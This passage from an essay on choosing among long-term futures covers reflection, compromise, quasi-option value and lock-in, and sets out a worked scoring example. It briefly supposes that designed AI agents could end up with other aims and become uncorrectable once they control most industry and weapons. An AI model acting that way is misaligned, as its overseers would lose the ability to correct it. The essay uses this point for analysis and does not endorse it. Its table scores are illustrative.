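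Indeterminacy arises when equally sensible ways of reflecting lead to different results. Suppose a man would score path A at 9 and path B at 5 if he read philosophy for ten years and then travelled, but would reverse those scores if he travelled first. Neither order is obviously the right one. Passivity is also a problem, because someone who waits to learn what an ideal self would want may treat their own values as facts to discover, when they partly have to choose them. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever aim to become whoever they would be in ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often here and now. They can still treat the results of reflection as advice. To compare paths, one can therefore try several kinds of reflection and check whether the ranking stays the same.

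Even if everyone reflected well, they might still disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, doubt that most people will come to aim at the best possible future. A moral truth, if there is one, may be too strange to motivate people, and without one, people who start from different values are unlikely to reach the same very specific ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade.

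Trade can make the weight *w* matter less. A contribution to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must stay recognisably human with people who think it must be radically different, and suggests they might be able to compromise. For example, the first group might keep the Earth and the nearby stars while the second settled distant galaxies. If this path scored 9 on present values and 11 on B's, its total would be 11 − 2*w*. It would beat both A and B for any *w* between about 0.17 and 0.89, so people who disagreed widely about the weight could still choose it.

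Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who wants more galaxies could threaten to fill one with suffering unless others hand over theirs. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such threats could cancel or reverse the gains. The compromise path therefore needs protection against extortion, and any score for it should include the chance that this protection fails.

### Keeping the choice open

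People who are unsure which values to use may do better to choose a path that lets them decide later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) develops this idea for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land.

Suppose a town can dam a valley now or wait for one period. The dam would bring 5 units in each period. The untouched valley brings 3 units in the first period, and in the second it will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances. Building now brings 5 + 5 = 10, while keeping the valley for good brings 3 + 5 = 8 on average. If the town has to decide everything today, it should build.

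But suppose the town can wait and find out what the valley is worth. It then keeps the valley if the answer is 10 and builds if the answer is 0, which gives an average of 7.5 in the second period. Adding the 3 units from the first period gives 10.5, so waiting is better than building. This total is also 2.5 more than the town would get by keeping the valley regardless, and economists call this difference quasi-option value. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn. If the town could remove the dam without cost, or would learn nothing by waiting, the extra value would disappear.

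Waiting doesn't always help people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher proved their result for cases in which information arrives whether or not anyone builds. People can discover some things only by trying them. If nobody makes an emulated mind, we may never learn how such a mind would judge its own life. A small trial that people can stop may then be more useful than waiting or full commitment, although someone who makes a conscious mind for a trial can't simply switch it off.

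Economists have also studied what to do when people don't know what they will want in future. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that this uncertainty can be a powerful reason for conservation too. The town's grandchildren may or may not love valleys, and leaving the valley alone lets them have it if they do.

Keeping the option open serves the grandchildren's values, which may not be ours. Suppose the chance is *p* that people will build the dam in the second period whatever they learn, because they no longer care about valleys. Judged by present values, waiting is then worth 10.5 − 2.5*p*, and it beats building now only if *p* is below 0.2. Someone who wants to keep the option open for the sake of present values therefore has to protect later people's concern for valleys as well as the valley itself. Someone who cares mainly about letting later people choose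 can accept a higher *p*.

### Whether the choice would last

These methods matter little if every path leads to the same outcome. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods. People who make this objection often treat extinction as an exception because it can't be undone, and so conclude that preventing it matters far more than improving the future if humanity survives.

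MacAskill replies that several developments, some of them fairly likely within our lifetimes, could make the effects of a choice last for an extremely long time. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he lists institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of being, and minds that can make lasting changes to themselves. A law usually weakens when the people who believed in it die, but an immortal ruler could keep enforcing it. He isn't very confident that such developments will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that steering them would be very valuable.

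His conclusion doesn't require lock-in to be likely. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the effect of a choice fades after 100 years and a 5 per cent chance that it lasts for a million. The expected duration is

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,095 years,

and almost all of it comes from the smaller chance. But the calculation is only as good as the 5 per cent, which nobody knows how to measure. It also assumes that people can predict whether the lasting effect will be good. If they are as likely to lock in the worse path as the better one, the two cases cancel out.

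Lasting choices are harder to correct. People therefore have reason to choose paths that keep options open before any development that would make choices last, and to be far more confident about a value before making it permanent than before acting on it.

### A procedure for comparing paths

These methods answer different parts of the problem, so a reasonable procedure can use all of them:

1. **Check that the path is admissible.** Say which rivals it faces and for how long, since even a small growth handicap can compound. If nobody knows whether the path would survive, give a probability.
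2. **State which continuity it keeps.** Judge content, process and lineage separately.
3. **Score it from several standpoints.** Use at least present values, the values the path would produce and the values people might reach after reflection. Someone who accepts the impartial welfare view should add a score for that. Keep the scores separate before averaging them, and explain how the scales compare.
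4. **Check reversibility.** Ask how long people could still change course, and whether those with the power to do so would still want to.
5. **Check that somebody can steer towards it.** Name who would act, what they would do and how much it would change the chance of reaching the path.
6. **Report which assumptions change the ranking.** Give the weight or probability at which another path would win. If the present rate of moral change comes out as exactly the best one, apply the reversal test.

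Averaging can also hide a serious fault in a path, even when the path is judged from only one standpoint. Suppose path C scores 0.9 for happiness, 0.9 for knowledge and 0.1 for freedom, while path D scores 0.6 for each. C has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.6. But if a future without freedom is worth little however happy it is, multiplying the scores is more accurate, and D comes out higher, at 0.22 against 0.08. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) discusses value as a product of factors as one reason why very good futures may be fragile. Anyone who follows the procedure should therefore say how they combined the parts of a score.

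A path that is unlikely to come about by accident can still be easy to reach for people who aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. The check on steering therefore depends more on whether anyone with influence wants to reach good paths than on how rare those paths are.

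### The procedure applied to four paths

The table scores the four imagined paths from 0 to 10. The scores are made up and are there only to show how the procedure works.

| Path | Present values | Values the path would produce | Values after reflection | Chance that it is admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced humans | 8 | 8 | 6 | 30% |
| Emulated minds | 5 | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Artificial agents designed to carry human values | 6 | 8 | 9 | 60% |
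| Automated economy without that aim | 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |

Enhanced humans get the lowest chance of being admissible because bodies and brains may be hard to improve as fast as machines. They have the clearest continuity of lineage, and they could also have continuity of process if people chose their own enhancements. But they might keep present mistakes, so the path scores lower after reflection.

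Emulated minds would begin with human memories and values, but people disagree about whether a copy continues a person's life. If the minds copied themselves quickly, selection could change their values within a few years. The designed agents could maintain continuity of content, and also of process if they kept learning from argument as people do. They would continue our lineage only in Hanson's broad sense. The automated economy offers no reliable continuity of content or process.

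The automated economy scores 10 on its own values because its machines might want only growth. If they want nothing at all, nobody can give it that score, and the cell should be blank. The first calculation leaves that column out for this reason, and because the values a path produces may come from selection pressure rather than reflection.

If present values get twice the weight of values after reflection, enhanced humans score 7.3, the designed agents 7, emulated minds 5.3 and the automated economy 1. The enhanced humans' small lead disappears if present values get less than 1.5 times the weight of values after reflection.

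Competition changes the order. If any path that isn't admissible turns into the automated economy, the expected score of enhanced humans is

0.3 × 7.3 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 2.9.

Emulated minds score 3.6 and the designed agents 4.6. Enhanced humans would rank first again only if their chance of being admissible were above about 57 per cent. A treaty protecting them from faster rivals could therefore affect the ranking more than a modest change in anyone's moral views.

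The score for the designed agents also assumes that the design works. If it fails, they may become agents with other aims, and the path may again end as the automated economy. Assuming failure leads there, emulated minds score higher if the chance of a successful design is below about 72 per cent. A person's choice between these two paths may therefore depend more on how likely they think the design is to work than on their ethical views.

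Including the values that each path would produce makes less difference than one might expect. If we again leave competition aside, give those values a weight of *l*, and divide the rest equally between present values and reflection, the automated economy beats all three other paths only when *l* is above about 0.82. That means giving the successors' opinion of their own world more than four times the weight of present values and reflection combined.

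Enhancement is easier to reverse than the other paths while many people remain unenhanced, since they can still choose differently. People can't reverse the emulated path just by switching off the emulated minds, because that might count as killing them. They might be able to correct the designed agents early on, but not once the agents control most industry and weapons. The automated economy is hardest to reverse, both for the same reason and because there may be nobody left who wants to reverse it.

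The automated economy may come about without anyone planning it, through many separate decisions to cut costs. The other paths need somebody to act. Governments could license enhancements or set rules for copying minds, and AI companies could decide what their systems are for. Rules about space could matter for all four paths. *How to make the future better* points out that whoever seized the unclaimed resources of the solar system might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could then dominate everybody else without a war. Countries might find it easier to agree on how to share those resources before any country can reach them.

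People may also be able to take the paths in sequence. Suppose the designed agents' score of 7 is an average of two equally likely scores, 10 and 4. If people could spend a century as enhanced humans and learn which score is right, they would switch if it was 10 and otherwise stay at 7.3. The average would then be about 8.7, higher than for choosing either path now, but only if no rival takes over during the century and the people choosing then still care which score is right.
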